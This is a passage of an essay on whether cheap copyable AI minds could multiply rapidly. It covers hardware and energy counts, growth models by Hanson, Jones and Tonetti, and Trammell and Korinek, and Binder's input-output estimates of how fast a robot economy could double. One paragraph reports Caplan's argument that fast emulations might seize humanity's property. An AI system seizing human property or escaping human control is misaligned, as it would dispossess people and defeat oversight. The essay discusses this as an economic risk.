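Suppose someone wrote a program as capable as a person that needed no more computing power than a brain. The number of copies existing hardware could run would be roughly its total operations per second divided by 10^15, the central estimate for one brain.

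A server that does 30 × 10^15 operations per second could then run 30 brain-equivalents. It draws about 12 kilowatts, or 400 watts per brain-equivalent, which is 20 times as much as a human brain. The server costs about $275,000, or $425,000 with its share of the building, cooling and power supply. The larger figure comes to about $14,000 per brain-equivalent.

The International Energy Agency projected in November 2026 that the world's data centres would use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, roughly double the 2025 figure. That is an average of 114 gigawatts, which would run about 285 million brain-equivalents at 400 watts each. Running continuously, they would supply as many working hours as 1.25 billion people working full-time, or about 2,000 hours a year each.

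The estimate for the brain could be a hundred times too high or too low, and the answer changes in proportion. The last column of the table below gives the cost of 2,000 hours of work, assuming a server lasts five years and electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

| Operations per second to match a brain | Power for each | Number run on 114 gigawatts | Cost of a worker's yearly hours |
|---|---|---|---|
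| 10^13 | 4 watts | 28.5 billion | $7 |
| 10^15 | 400 watts | 285 million | $730 |
| 10^17 | 40 kilowatts | 2.85 million | $73,000 |

The low estimate implies more than three machine minds for every person alive, while the high estimate implies about as many as there are people in Rome. The cost varies just as much, but even the highest figure is only about a professional's salary. This uncertainty therefore does little to weaken premise 3, but it greatly changes how many minds could exist in 2030.

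The calculation leaves out several important factors. Data centres also store photographs and stream films, so AI won't use all their electricity. Servers rarely run at their full rated speed, partly because of the memory problem described above. But chips in 2030 will probably do more computing per watt than today's.

The biggest assumption is that the right software will exist, because computing power alone doesn't produce ability. A future AI might also need much more or much less computing than a brain does for the same work. Machines can need far less on narrow tasks, as with a pocket calculator, which is better at long division than any person.

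### What extra copies add

If a model gets half of a set of problems right, running more copies will solve more of them only if the copies don't all fail on the same problems. When each attempt has an independent 50% chance of success, ten attempts at a problem will include at least one right answer 99.9% of the time. But ten copies do no better than one if the model always solves the same half of the problems and never solves the rest.

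Real systems fall somewhere in between. In the physics experiment, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 hit its output limit on one problem with web access but solved it without web access, so a second attempt can help. But all five agents failed one problem that asked them to work backwards from a curve to the equation that produced it. With web access, the other four agents solved no problem that Astra didn't. On the black hole problem, two models from different companies both used formulas for five dimensions when the question required four. If competing products fail in the same ways, exact copies of one product surely will too.

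Shared faults are also harder to contain than one person's mistakes. A fault that makes one copy misread a tax rule will affect every return the copies prepare using that rule.

Some work also has to happen in order. If a tenth of a research project consists of waiting for one result before planning the next experiment, unlimited copies can't finish the project more than ten times as fast. Human review may also slow the work, because a researcher who runs sixteen agents still has to read what they produce, and a thousand agents would produce more than anyone could check. Better agents could check one another, but they might miss the same errors.

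A physical job requires a body as well as a program. AI-controlled robots can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, but these tasks are far from what a plumber or a miner does. Binder argues that control has long been the main obstacle, because people have used remote-controlled arms for skilled jobs such as handling radioactive material since the late 1940s. If so, better AI should bring better robots. Once one robot had learned plumbing, its program could be copied as easily as any other file, but each new robot would still need motors, metal and a battery. The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, and Binder expects a mass-produced full-size robot to cost tens of thousands of dollars.

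Purely mental work needs less equipment, but that equipment is in short supply. According to the International Energy Agency, delays in connecting to the electricity grid and shortages of memory, power equipment and chip-packaging factories are holding back the growth of data centres. Duplicating the software for another million copies would take almost no time, but running them at 30 to a server would require more than 33,000 new servers and 400 megawatts of electricity, about the output of a medium-sized power station.

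## Economic models of a cheap supply of minds

Even if another million copies can be run, somebody has to pay for the servers and electricity, and will keep paying only while the copies' work is worth more than it costs. Premise 4 assumes that the work will still be worth it when there are enormous numbers of copies. Economists' predictions range from an economy that doubles every month to one that is still growing at only 2.5% a year in 2075.

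### Copying until it stops paying

Hanson described the basic mechanism in his 1994 essay on uploads. His example is an uploaded contract lawyer who doesn't care whether there are more people like her. An investor offers to pay for a copy, and things then go roughly as follows:

1. The copy can start work at once. It needs a computer and perhaps a robot body, but no childhood and no law school.
2. The investor lends it the money for the hardware, and the copy repays the loan from its fees.
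3. The lawyer agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living despite the debt.
4. Each new copy competes with other contract lawyers, which pushes fees down. While fees are still above what a copy needs, another copy is worth making.
5. Copying stops when fees barely cover the hardware, its running costs and the lowest standard of living that any willing lawyer will accept.

Most uploads might refuse, but Hanson argues that a few willing ones would be enough because each can supply any number of copies. There would be more contract lawyers than before, but many of the original lawyers would have lost their jobs, and a large fraction of all contract lawyers would be copies of one woman. In trades where no expert had been uploaded, copies would first have to borrow enough money to learn the job.

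Talent would also stop commanding much of a premium, because a brilliant emulation is as easy to copy as a mediocre one. In a passage from *The Age of Em* (2016) quoted by Econlib, Hanson predicts that an economy of emulations would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than ours, which hires fewer lawyers partly because they are expensive.

The lawyer's consent matters only if copies have a say. A company that owned the software would compare the fee with the cost of the hardware, so it would make at least as many copies as if consent were required.

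How much uploads earn depends on competition. Hanson assumes that there are too many willing uploads for them to conspire to keep fees high. He notes that a family of copies with a rare skill might instead behave like a software company, limiting its numbers and charging well above cost to recover what it spent on training. A firm that owned the only mind able to do a job might therefore run far fewer copies than the world could afford. But in a 2006 debate with Hughes, a bioethicist who wanted governments to slow such a transition and redistribute the gains, Hanson insisted that wages could stay far above the cost of an upload only if somebody prevented the vast majority of uploads from existing.

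A more basic objection is that free software is no reason to buy hardware. Bill Woolsey, commenting at Econlib (2016), pointed out that people build computers for some purpose and make as much software as they need to run them. He couldn't see why anyone would devote most of society's resources to housing more emulations. Another commenter replied that a million times as many people working on batteries, fusion and cancer would surely achieve something. Hanson's answer, in an earlier Econlib comment thread, was that a subsistence economy mostly produces what its workers need to subsist, which for emulations means computers, energy and cooling.

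In his answer, Hanson explains what such an economy would produce, but not who would want it to grow. Peasants had children for their own reasons, but investors need a return. If the copies mostly make hardware for further copies, the return must eventually come from something somebody wants, even if that is only more copies. Hanson expected competition to favour uploads who wanted to be copied, but that is a claim about values, not prices.

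### Hanson's growth model

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), put machine minds into a standard model of economic growth:

*Y* = *A* × *L*^α × *K*^β × *M*^γ

Here *Y* is output, *A* is the general level of technology, *L* is labour, *M* is ordinary computers, and *K* is all other capital, such as factories and training. An exponent of 0.25 on labour means that 1% more labour raises output by about 0.25%. Machine minds are part of *L*, which includes human workers and any machines able to replace them.

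In steady growth, other capital grows as fast as output. The stock of computers grows faster, because people spend a constant share of a growing income on machines that keep getting cheaper. Let *g* be the growth rate of output, *a* that of technology, *h* that of the human population, and *c* the rate at which computer prices fall. Without machine minds,

*g* = *a* + α*h* + β*g* + γ(*g* + *c*), which gives *g* = (*a* + α*h* + γ*c*) / (1 − β − γ).

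Once machine minds are worth making, people can buy labour just as they buy computers, so labour also grows at the rate *g* + *c*. The result is

*g* = (*a* + (α + γ)*c*) / (1 − α − β − γ).

Hanson set α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. He assumed that the population grows by 1.5% a year, that technology improves by 1% a year, and that computer prices halve every two years, which makes *c* about 34.7%. Without machine minds, growth is then (0.01 + 0.00375 + 0.0069) / 0.48, or 4.3% a year. With them, growth is (0.01 + 0.0936) / 0.23, or 45% a year.

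Hanson also considered jobs that only people can do, perhaps because customers like the status of having a human servant. If human labour keeps an exponent of 0.05, the economy doubles every 27 months. The first three rows below are his cases. The other two rows, and the last column, come from applying his equations.

| Case | Growth per year | Economy doubles in | Machine minds double in |
|---|---|---|---|
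| No machine minds | 4.3% | 16 years | – |
| Machines can do every job | 45% | 18 months | 10 months |
| Human-only jobs keep a 5% share | 31% | 27 months | 13 months |
| Human-only jobs keep a 15% share | 14% | 5 years | 17 months |
| Machines can do every job, but computers stop getting cheaper | 4.3% | 16 years | 16 years |

The bottom row fits poorly with premise 4. If computer prices stopped falling, an economy in which machines could do every job would grow no faster than Hanson's economy without them. After an initial burst of copying when machine minds first became worthwhile, their number would double only every 16 years. Most of the rapid growth in Hanson's example comes from cheaper hardware, and copying merely lets the whole economy benefit from it.

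This result depends on an assumption Hanson made to be conservative. His exponents add up to 0.77, so doubling every input raises output by only about 70%. If doubling the inputs doubled output, the number of machines could keep growing at a steady rate even without technical progress. If the exponents are raised by a fifth, and general technology improves more slowly so that growth starts at the same rate, the doubling time with machine minds falls from 18 months to less than six.

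The model is even more sensitive in a version where technology improves with production experience. Reducing human labour's share from 25% to 24.1% shortens the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 24% there is no steady growth rate. Nobody can measure the relevant quantities that precisely, so we can't use the model to predict when growth would take off.

### Falling wages and rich owners

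In Hanson's model, wages fall with the price of computers that can do people's jobs. Suppose such a computer costs $10,000, investors want 5% interest, and the price is falling by about 35% a year. The machine must earn about $4,000 a year to cover the interest and its loss of value. Two years later, a new one costs $5,000 and has to earn only $2,000. Anyone who charges more than this for the same work will lose it to a machine, so human wages also halve every two years, and nothing in the model keeps them above what a person needs to live.

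Wages can rise for a long time before they fall. While computers do only some of the jobs, they make the remaining human work more valuable, much as a better oven makes a baker more valuable. Rising wages today are therefore weak evidence against falling wages later. The change could also be quick. In one of Hanson's examples, computers go from doing a quarter of all job types to three quarters in four years.

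Owners of capital do well throughout. Ten years of growth at 45% makes output about 90 times larger, so someone with a constant share of the economy's capital becomes about 90 times richer, while the competitive wage falls to 1/32 of its starting level. In 1994 Hanson advised readers to rely less on their own ability to work by investing in assets such as mutual funds. He acknowledged that politicians might have to tax uploads to compensate the many people who own almost nothing besides that ability.

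Human owners could also lose their property. The economist Bryan Caplan pointed out in his June 2016 review at Econlib that fast emulations would live through millennia in one human year. If each generation of them had a 0.5% chance of seizing humanity's property, the chance over the year would be about 40%. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson had called a comfortable retirement for humans "a reasonable hope". He replied in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, stressing that calling it a reasonable hope is different from telling people not to worry.

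Wages are less certain to fall than minds are to become cheap. Trammell and Korinek rework Hanson's model so that technical progress improves ordinary equipment but doesn't make machine workers cheaper. Wages then stagnate rather than fall. If machines are good but imperfect substitutes for people, wages can even rise faster and faster, although labour's share of income still shrinks towards zero.

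### When other work stays scarce

In Hanson's production function, an input's share of income stays the same however scarce or plentiful the input becomes, which matters a great deal for premise 4. The Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti think scarcity constrains real economies much more than this function implies. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), they describe production as a set of tasks that all depend on one another, where the scarcest tasks, which they call weak links, limit total output.

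The key number is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily buyers switch to an input that has become cheaper. If the price of one input falls by 1% relative to the others, buyers use about σ% more of it relative to the others. Hanson's model implies that σ is 1, while Jones and Tonetti use 0.3.

Suppose machines cut the price of contract lawyers' work to a twentieth, and nothing else changes. If σ is 1, clients buy 20 times as much of it. If σ is 0.3, they buy only two and a half times as much, and even a thousandfold fall in price would raise the quantity only eightfold. If σ is 2, they buy 400 times as much. Cheap minds become enormously numerous only if people keep finding new uses for them. Food is a discouraging precedent, because people spent a smaller share of their income on it as it became plentiful.

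Jones and Tonetti also calculate what unlimited work of one kind would be worth. If tasks that account for a share *s* of the economy become infinitely productive, and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ / (1 − σ)).

Software is about 2% of American output, so infinite software would raise output by about 2% if σ, the elasticity of substitution, is 0.5. All cognitive work might account for a third of output. Making it infinitely productive would raise output by 50% if σ is 0.5, and by less than a fifth if σ is 0.3.

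These figures are for an economy in which displaced workers stay idle. If everyone who had done cognitive work moved into physical jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the same formula with σ = 0.3 would give a gain of nearly 50%. That is still a one-off gain, and even an unlimited supply of minds could not raise it further. If minds can only think, while bodies, machines and buildings remain scarce, premise 4 fails quite early.

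It matters whether the weak links are permanent. Jones and Tonetti consider a world in which machines can never do 5% of tasks, such as calming a confused patient with dementia through the night or running a kindergarten. Unlimited automation of everything else would raise output 20-fold if σ is 0.5, but less than fourfold if σ is 0.3. After that, the economy could grow only as fast as people got better at the remaining tasks, a rate Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year. Hanson's economy also has human-only jobs with a 5% share, yet it doubles every 27 months, mostly because he uses a different σ.

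Jones and Tonetti's evidence for weak links comes from American history. They estimate that if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, the private business sector would have lost 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023. Improving machines at the tasks they already do soon adds little, because the tasks they can't do limit output, so most growth has come from giving machines new tasks. The weakest part of this analysis is the data on when each task was automated, which Jones and Tonetti got by asking ChatGPT. They call this a "heroic measurement". Lowering σ to 0.1 reduces the estimated loss from 87% to 57%, which is still most of the growth.

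Jones and Tonetti then use the model to project future growth, letting automation speed up research as well as production. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% above the old trend. For the next 75 years, it makes almost no difference whether machines eventually do every task or only 97% of them. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people.

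The computer-industry case is more relevant to the saturation argument, though some readers think even its growth is too slow. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) gives Jones's fastest scenario as 13% growth by 2040 and predicts at least 30%, because it expects automation to come earlier than Jones does. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces the wider disagreement between economists and AI researchers largely to how seriously each group takes weak links. Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) agrees that growth would accelerate once machines had taken over the vast majority of weak links. In his example of a weak link, computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. The newest models can make many such decisions, though not reliably enough to work without people.

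Daron Acemoglu's much-quoted estimate is smaller still, but it measures something different. His 2024 paper *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* multiplies the fraction of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on each, so cutting the cost of 5% of all work by 13% would raise productivity by 0.65%. His own estimate is at most 0.66% over ten years, and he suspects that even this is too high, because the early evidence comes from tasks that are easy to learn. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives the corresponding rise in GDP as 1.1 to 1.6% over the decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's inputs and estimated that AI would add about 0.7 percentage points a year to productivity growth, roughly ten times his annual figure.

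According to CEPR's *Will AI transform economic growth?*, Korinek thinks Acemoglu's figure was a reasonable description of the AI that existed in 2024. That seems fair, since Acemoglu's method works well for a tool that makes some tasks cheaper. But it is of little use for estimating the effects of a machine that can do nearly all tasks.

### Growth explosions

Trammell and Korinek distinguish two kinds of growth explosion. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit, perhaps from 3% to 30% and then 300%, but output remains finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite by a definite date. Physics rules out a Type II explosion, and eventually a Type I explosion too, so they treat both as descriptions of a period before land or energy runs short. The table gives some of their results for an economy whose machines keep improving.

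| How well machines replace people | Role of land and other fixed resources | Long-run growth | Human wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly | Ignored | Unchanged | Rise to a higher level |
| Well, but not perfectly | Ignored | Type I explosion | Rise faster and faster |
| Perfectly | Ignored | Type I explosion | Stay low |
| Perfectly | Machines can partly make up for a shortage (Hanson's case) | Faster but steady | Fall towards zero |
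| Perfectly | Machines can't make up for a shortage | Unchanged | Fall towards zero |

In the last row, growth stops when the fixed resource runs short, and its owners end up with nearly all the income. A saturated planet would look much like this, with minds so cheap and numerous that a place to put one would be worth more than the mind itself.

Trammell and Korinek also discuss a model by Dilip Mookherjee and Debraj Ray in which making robots takes labour. If people always have to supply that labour, robots can raise output to a higher level but can't keep it growing. Growth lasts only if a unit of robot labour, given enough equipment, can produce more than one new unit. A cheap supply of minds therefore wouldn't sustain growth if the minds couldn't build their own hardware.

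Automating research can add a second feedback loop. Better technology raises output, people save part of the output as capital, and the capital pays for more research. In the simplest version of Trammell and Korinek's model, the strength of the loop is

*F* = λ / ((1 − *k*)(1 − φ)).

Here *k* is the exponent on capital in production, λ measures how strongly research responds to extra capital, and φ is negative if each discovery makes the next one harder. A Type II explosion occurs if *F* is above 1, and growth gradually slows if *F* is below 1.

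Jones and Tonetti's calibration sets λ to 1 and φ to −2. With those values and today's *k* of about a third, *F* is only 0.5, even if machines do all the research. *F* passes 1 when *k* passes two thirds, so machines would also have to take over about half of the work people now do in production. This fits Trammell and Korinek's general conclusion that automating research may not be enough by itself.

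Progress in one research field can also speed up progress in another. Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek model this feedback across research sectors, and Jones and Tonetti cite their work among papers that raise the possibility of explosive growth. Here too, small differences in hard-to-measure numbers determine whether progress accelerates or stops. Suppose each doubling in the quality of AI software leads to 1.5 doublings in the quality of chips, and each doubling in chips leads to 0.8 of a doubling in software. One doubling in software then leads to 1.2 more, which lead to another 1.44, and progress accelerates. If the 0.8 were 0.5, each round would be three quarters as large as the one before, and software would level off after about four doublings in all, counting the first.

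*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) connects this feedback to the number of minds. More efficient software lets the same chips run more automated researchers, so efficiency gains act like population growth. Software that becomes more capable but no more efficient leaves the number of researchers fixed, and in this model a fixed number can't sustain exponential growth. Building more chips would also increase the population, and the saturation argument relies on this method.

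Shortages could weaken any of these loops. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists human labour, data, and computing power for training, experiments and running the models. A thousand extra automated researchers are little help if they all have to wait for the same chips to test their ideas. Data might limit growth less than it seems to. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), accumulating data or capital alone produces only finite growth, but accumulating both makes growth unbounded because each reinforces the other.

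### Caplan's objections

In *The Age of Em*, the economy doubles every month, much faster than in Hanson's earlier model. Hanson bases this rate partly on how quickly machines might reproduce themselves and partly on history. Farming economies grew far faster than foraging ones, and industrial economies grew far faster again, so another jump of similar size would bring the doubling time down to between a week and a month.

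Caplan called this the book's "single craziest claim". In his review at Econlib, he argued that hundreds of bottlenecks, from zoning rules to natural resources, would get in the way, and that people would have to do any crucial task emulations were bad at, which would be slow. He said he would be amazed if emulations even doubled the growth rate. Hanson replied at Overcoming Bias that someone could have said the same before farming or industry. Obstacles probably did delay those changes, but people eventually overcame them, and a city or nation that might soon dominate the world would have a strong reason to overcome them again. Caplan answered at Econlib that monthly doubling means overcoming "an accelerating series of bottlenecks", and he put its chance at one in a million even if emulations arrive.

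One in a million seems far too confident for a situation nobody has seen. But Caplan is right to distrust an extrapolation from two earlier jumps, and Hanson's similar projection from 1998 now looks poor. Its median estimate was that around 2025 the economy would start doubling every one or two years. There is no sign of this in late 2026, though Hanson said the uncertainty was large.

Caplan also thought that employers would copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics who never complain, and treat the copies as slaves. He argued that threats of pain could motivate even skilled workers if they weren't free to quit, citing Stalin's nuclear scientists. In his second reply, Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson objects that the most productive people he knows are nothing like robots, and that he found no research suggesting that robot-like workers or tortured slaves do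 best in modern jobs. Whether Caplan is right matters greatly for the copies' lives but hardly affects how many there would be, because an owner of docile slaves and a lender to free workers would both stop making copies when another copy no longer covered its costs.

Caplan's most general complaint is that Hanson mechanically applies growth theory to a situation it was never designed for. The same complaint applies to the slow-growth models. Jones and Tonetti's σ and their rates of machine improvement describe decades in which no machine could do most people's jobs, and σ might be quite different once machines could. Economists can use the models to work out what follows from a given degree of replacement, but they need evidence about machines to estimate that degree.

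*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), written by economists on different sides of the debate, uses one model with three assumptions about what AI will be able to do by 2030: modest, substantial and extreme. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth.

An assumption about construction is equally important to the saturation argument. In Hanson's growth model, people can turn output into any kind of capital instantly, as if a chip factory were ready as soon as someone paid for it. Real factories take years to build, and their machinery comes from other factories.

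## Production data on how fast machines could copy themselves

Governments keep detailed records of what factories buy from one another. Damon Binder's four-part series *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses the American records to investigate whether machinery could multiply as quickly as premise 5 requires, and is probably the most careful attempt so far to answer that question.

The method dates from the 1930s, when the economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output tables to track what each industry needs from every other. In 1945 he used them to predict how much steel the United States would need in 1950 and, as Binder notes in AI Frontiers, came within a couple of percentage points. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest an economy could grow if it put all its output back into production.

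### How the calculation works

Imagine an economy with only two sectors. One makes steel and electric power, and the other makes machinery. Robots do all the work for free, and nothing wears out. For each dollar of yearly output, the sectors need the following:

| Sector | Steel and power used up each year | Steel in its buildings | Machinery installed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel and power | $0.20 | $0.50 | $1.50 |
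| Machinery | $0.30 | $0.50 | $0.50 |

Suppose each of the two sectors makes $100 of goods a year. Together they use up $50 of steel and power, which leaves $50 for new buildings. The existing buildings contain $100 of steel, so the stock of buildings can grow by 50% a year. The sectors hold $200 of machinery and make another $100 of it each year, so that stock can also grow by 50%. Since both stocks can grow at the same rate, the economy doubles about every 17 months if it puts new capital to work immediately.

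Other mixes grow more slowly. If the steel and power sector were twice as large, the economy would hold $350 of machinery but still make only $100 of new machinery a year, so its machinery could grow by at most 29% a year. Some of the steel would lie unused.

In general, the calculation looks for a mix of outputs *x* and a growth rate *g* that satisfy

*x* = *Ax* + *gBx*.

Here *A* lists what each sector uses up per dollar of output, and *B* lists the buildings and machinery it holds. The economy uses up *Ax* of its output and installs the rest as new capacity. Only one growth rate allows a steady mix in which every sector produces something. This rate is the economy's self-reproduction rate, the fastest it can grow by reinvesting everything. Mathematically, the rate is an eigenvalue and the mix is its eigenvector. If a tenth of all buildings and machinery wore out each year, the rate in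 the example would fall from 50% to 40%.

### What the American data imply

Binder solved this equation for 398 American sectors. He used records of what each sector bought in 2017, along with figures for its buildings, equipment and wear. He also added public roads, water systems and power utilities. He assumed no new technology beyond what full automation requires.

With free labour and today's shift patterns, the self-reproduction rate is 61% a year, which means doubling in about 1.1 years. The table gives the doubling time in years as he adds further costs. Each row includes the costs in the rows above it.

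| Costs included | Today's shifts | Plants staffed round the clock | Plants that never stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (free labour) | 1.1 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Robots and computing | 1.2 | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| Poorer ores and costlier energy | 1.4 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| Building delays | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.73 |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

No real plant could match the last column, because machines need maintenance and time to cool. Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the second and third columns.

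Replacing the workers costs little compared with the value of their work. Binder assumes a robot body that costs $30,000 and works almost continuously. At $30 an hour, its work is worth about $260,000 a year, so it pays for itself in six weeks. A server that replaces more than a hundred office workers pays for itself in about a week. If robots and computing both cost ten times as much, the doubling time with round-the-clock staffing rises from 0.88 to 1.5 years. But the high estimate of the brain's computing needs is a hundred times the central one, and Binder accepts that a thousandfold increase could slow growth a lot.

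Metals are a slightly more serious problem. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the economy's capital means mining roughly as much again. Average copper ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% now. Binder estimates that miners would be working ore with 0.37% copper once the economy had doubled, and 0.15% once it was ten times its present size. Below about 0.1%, copper atoms sit inside the crystals of ordinary rock, and freeing them might take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. But mining is only about 1% of output, and aluminium can replace copper in most wiring. Binder thinks poorer metal ores would reduce the growth rate by only about two percentage points.

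Oil would run short much sooner. Binder estimates that the remaining oil could support building an economy twice as large as today's but not five times as large. Burning coal instead would be disastrous for the climate. Switching to nuclear power at projected 2030 costs would raise the doubling time from 0.88 years to 1.4, and switching to solar panels with four hours of battery storage would raise it to 1.5. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that four hours is not nearly enough for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed.

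Binder's ore estimates stop at ten times the present economy, a little over three doublings. Filling a planet with computers would take many more, and some metals might become an obstacle. Another commenter estimated that extracting today's supply of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the entire economy produces. Manufacturers would use less of both as prices rose, but gold is fairly important in electronics. Binder tested a twentyfold rise in the capital needed to mine iron, gold and silver, which reduced growth from 79% to 64% a year. Mining common rock would presumably be far worse.

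Delays matter more the faster an economy grows. In the two-sector example, suppose all new capital takes a year to become usable. The capital entering use then comes from the smaller output of a year earlier, so growth falls from 50% to 35% and the doubling time rises from 17 months to about two years. With the same delay, an economy that could otherwise double every seven weeks would take about six months.

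Binder assumes an average wait of six months for structures and one month for equipment. Tesla finished its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. Builders add materials gradually, so the average wait is about half the construction time, or six months for a one-year project. Even with a two-year average wait for structures, the economy could double in about a year and a half, not counting the effect of poorer ores.

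The largest slowdown in the table comes from consumption. The bottom row assumes that people weigh consumption now against more consumption later by a standard economic rule, which leads them to reinvest roughly half of output. If they reinvested only a fifth of what remained after replacing worn-out equipment, doubling would take about six years. Binder expects competition to keep reinvestment high. If two equal countries could each grow by 80% a year, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would have about twice the second's output after two years.

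The results are similar in other rich countries. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 of them, using a coarser set of 45 sectors. Excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose data he distrusts, the doubling times range from about one year in France and Finland to 1.8 years in Germany.

It seems fairly certain that ordinary factories can make goods worth as much as the factories themselves in a year or two. Today's economy grows far more slowly, partly because there would be nobody to staff extra factories.

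The fastest-growing economy would also contain few minds for its size, because data centres make up only 0.5% of its output. Machinery makes up 17%, compared with 1.1% of American output now, and construction makes up nearly 20%. By the turnpike theorem, the best long-term plan is usually to grow at the maximum rate for most of the period, whatever the final goal. Someone who wanted as many minds as possible in thirty years should therefore spend most of that time building steelworks and machine tools, and switch to computers towards the end.

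### Changing over from today's economy

The United States could not start growing at these rates immediately, because it makes too few machine tools relative to things like restaurant meals. In the second part of the series, Binder calculates the quickest way to shift from today's mix of industries to the fastest-growing one while people keep consuming as much as they do now.

Machinery and metal production are small now and could double within months. Electricity production would take longest to double, because the industry is already large and power stations need a lot of capital. It could not double in the first two years even if the economy reinvested everything it could. With realistic delays, it would double in about four years and again in roughly another two. The number of robots would grow from almost none to tens of millions within a few years.

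Physical goods would become more expensive at first because investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and construction crews. Binder thinks factories might employ more people during the boom.

The change-over could happen without most of the country taking part. In a simpler version of the model, investors put a fixed share of national output into a self-contained robot industry, which then reinvests everything it makes. If they invest 13%, about what the United States now spends on structures, equipment and housing, total output doubles in roughly five years. If they invest 0.1%, it doubles in about twelve. A small group of enthusiasts could therefore reach the first doubling only a few years later than a national effort would, provided that nobody stopped them and they could buy everything the new industry needed to get started.

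### Faster methods

Binder's one-year figure is based on the assumption that robots work in factories designed for people. In the third part, he lets production methods change, but only to techniques already used on a large scale, and his central estimate of the doubling time falls to between four and eight months.

He is most confident about the savings from removing people. A mine staffed by machines needs no offices or payroll department, and its vehicles need no cabs. AI managers might also bring average plants closer to the standard of the best ones.

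Another saving comes from making equipment less durable. A machine that lasts thirty years is a poor investment in an economy that doubles every year. The economy would grow about a billionfold in that time, so the machine would be a negligible part of the capital stock for almost all of its working life. It would be better to build something cheaper that wore out sooner. It is hard to judge how much cheaper it would be, and Binder relied on rough engineering estimates from the AI model Claude that were not based on measurements.

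Older production methods could also speed up growth. A 1947 steel mill used more workers and less machinery per tonne of steel than a modern one. Rising wages made this a disadvantage, but it would be an advantage if robots were cheap. By Binder's calculation, the free-labour growth rate of the American economy has more than halved since 1947 because firms have replaced workers with machines. Growth speeds up substantially when he lets 97 of the 398 sectors use the cheapest method from any of five years between 1947 and 2017. He limits the choice to those sectors because many other products have changed too much for such a comparison.

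### Energy payback

The fourth part covers a more basic limit, energy. Suppose a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and delivers 10 megajoules a day, so its energy payback time is ten days. If all the power from a field of these panels went into making more of them, the field could grow by at most a tenth each day and would need about a week to double. An economy that ran on such panels could not keep growing faster than that, however cheap everything else became.

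Every sector has a payback time of this kind, measured in its own product. In the two-sector example, adding $1 of yearly steel and power output takes about $1.19 of steel and power, including what goes into the new machinery. The payback time is so about 1.19 years, which limits growth to 84% a year. The economy actually grows at 50% a year, because it also has to expand the machinery sector.

In the energy part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder reports a payback time of 1.6 years for electricity from today's solar panels. An all-electric economy that relied on these panels would therefore take at least about 1.1 years to double, even if everything except power were free. By comparison, the payback time for machine tools in his tables is about a month.

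But manufacturers design those panels to survive about 25 years of weather, which accounts for most of their mass. In an economy that doubles every few months, a panel only has to last long enough to help build its successors. Binder designed a minimal system to last one year. Its panels are plastic films less than a tenth of a millimetre thick, which robots would unroll on the ground and staple down. Two even thinner layers of perovskite, a crystalline material that absorbs light well, generate the electricity. Iron-air batteries store power for the night, and aluminium lines carry it 1,000 kilometres.

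At the energy costs of today's manufacturing, this system would repay the energy used to make it in about ten days. Binder then adds the costs that this figure leaves out:

- The ten-day payback on its own would allow the power supply to double in about 7 days.
- Including the energy needed to build the smelters, factories and vehicles raises this to 13 days.
- Including the time needed to build them and process the materials raises it to 16 days.

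Versions with shorter power lines or no batteries could double in 9 to 23 days. If the factories needed as much capital as today's do, the 1,000-kilometre version would take about a month to double.

Nobody makes these panels on a large scale or has shown that they would last a year outdoors. A catalyst in the batteries has so far lasted only hundreds of hours in tests, and a year has 8,760 hours. But the result does not depend heavily on the one-year lifetime, because the whole system would return almost nine times the energy that went into it even if it lasted only three months. Claude helped with this design too, including the size of the factories.

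Materials would run short before the system covered much of the Earth. At 100 terawatts, more than five times the world's present energy use, it would need more caesium and iodine than all known reserves contain. Iodine is also available from seawater at a higher cost, and Binder expects that other panel designs could do without caesium. Tin supply would be a problem at about ten times that scale.

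A power supply that could double in weeks would not by itself let the whole economy double that fast. In Binder's tables for the current energy mix, making energy free raises the maximum growth rate only from 115% to about 150% a year, because machine tools, steel and other capital goods then limit growth. The energy study therefore shows that energy need not prevent very fast growth, but it does not show how fast machines could reproduce everything else.

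Scarce energy can also stop growth altogether. *Energy and Growth* (Lemoine, 2025) models an economy that needs energy to extract more energy, for instance by running machinery at an oil well. If each deposit yields too little, people cannot reinvest enough energy to keep up the supply, and the economy never settles into steady growth, an outcome Lemoine calls "energy-scarce degrowth". A solar power system that generated the energy used to build it in ten days would be very far from that problem, and even today's panels produce many times the energy used to make them.

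### Davidson and Hadshar's three stages

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar reached a similar initial doubling time a year before Binder, in the Forethought research note on the industrial explosion. They describe three stages:

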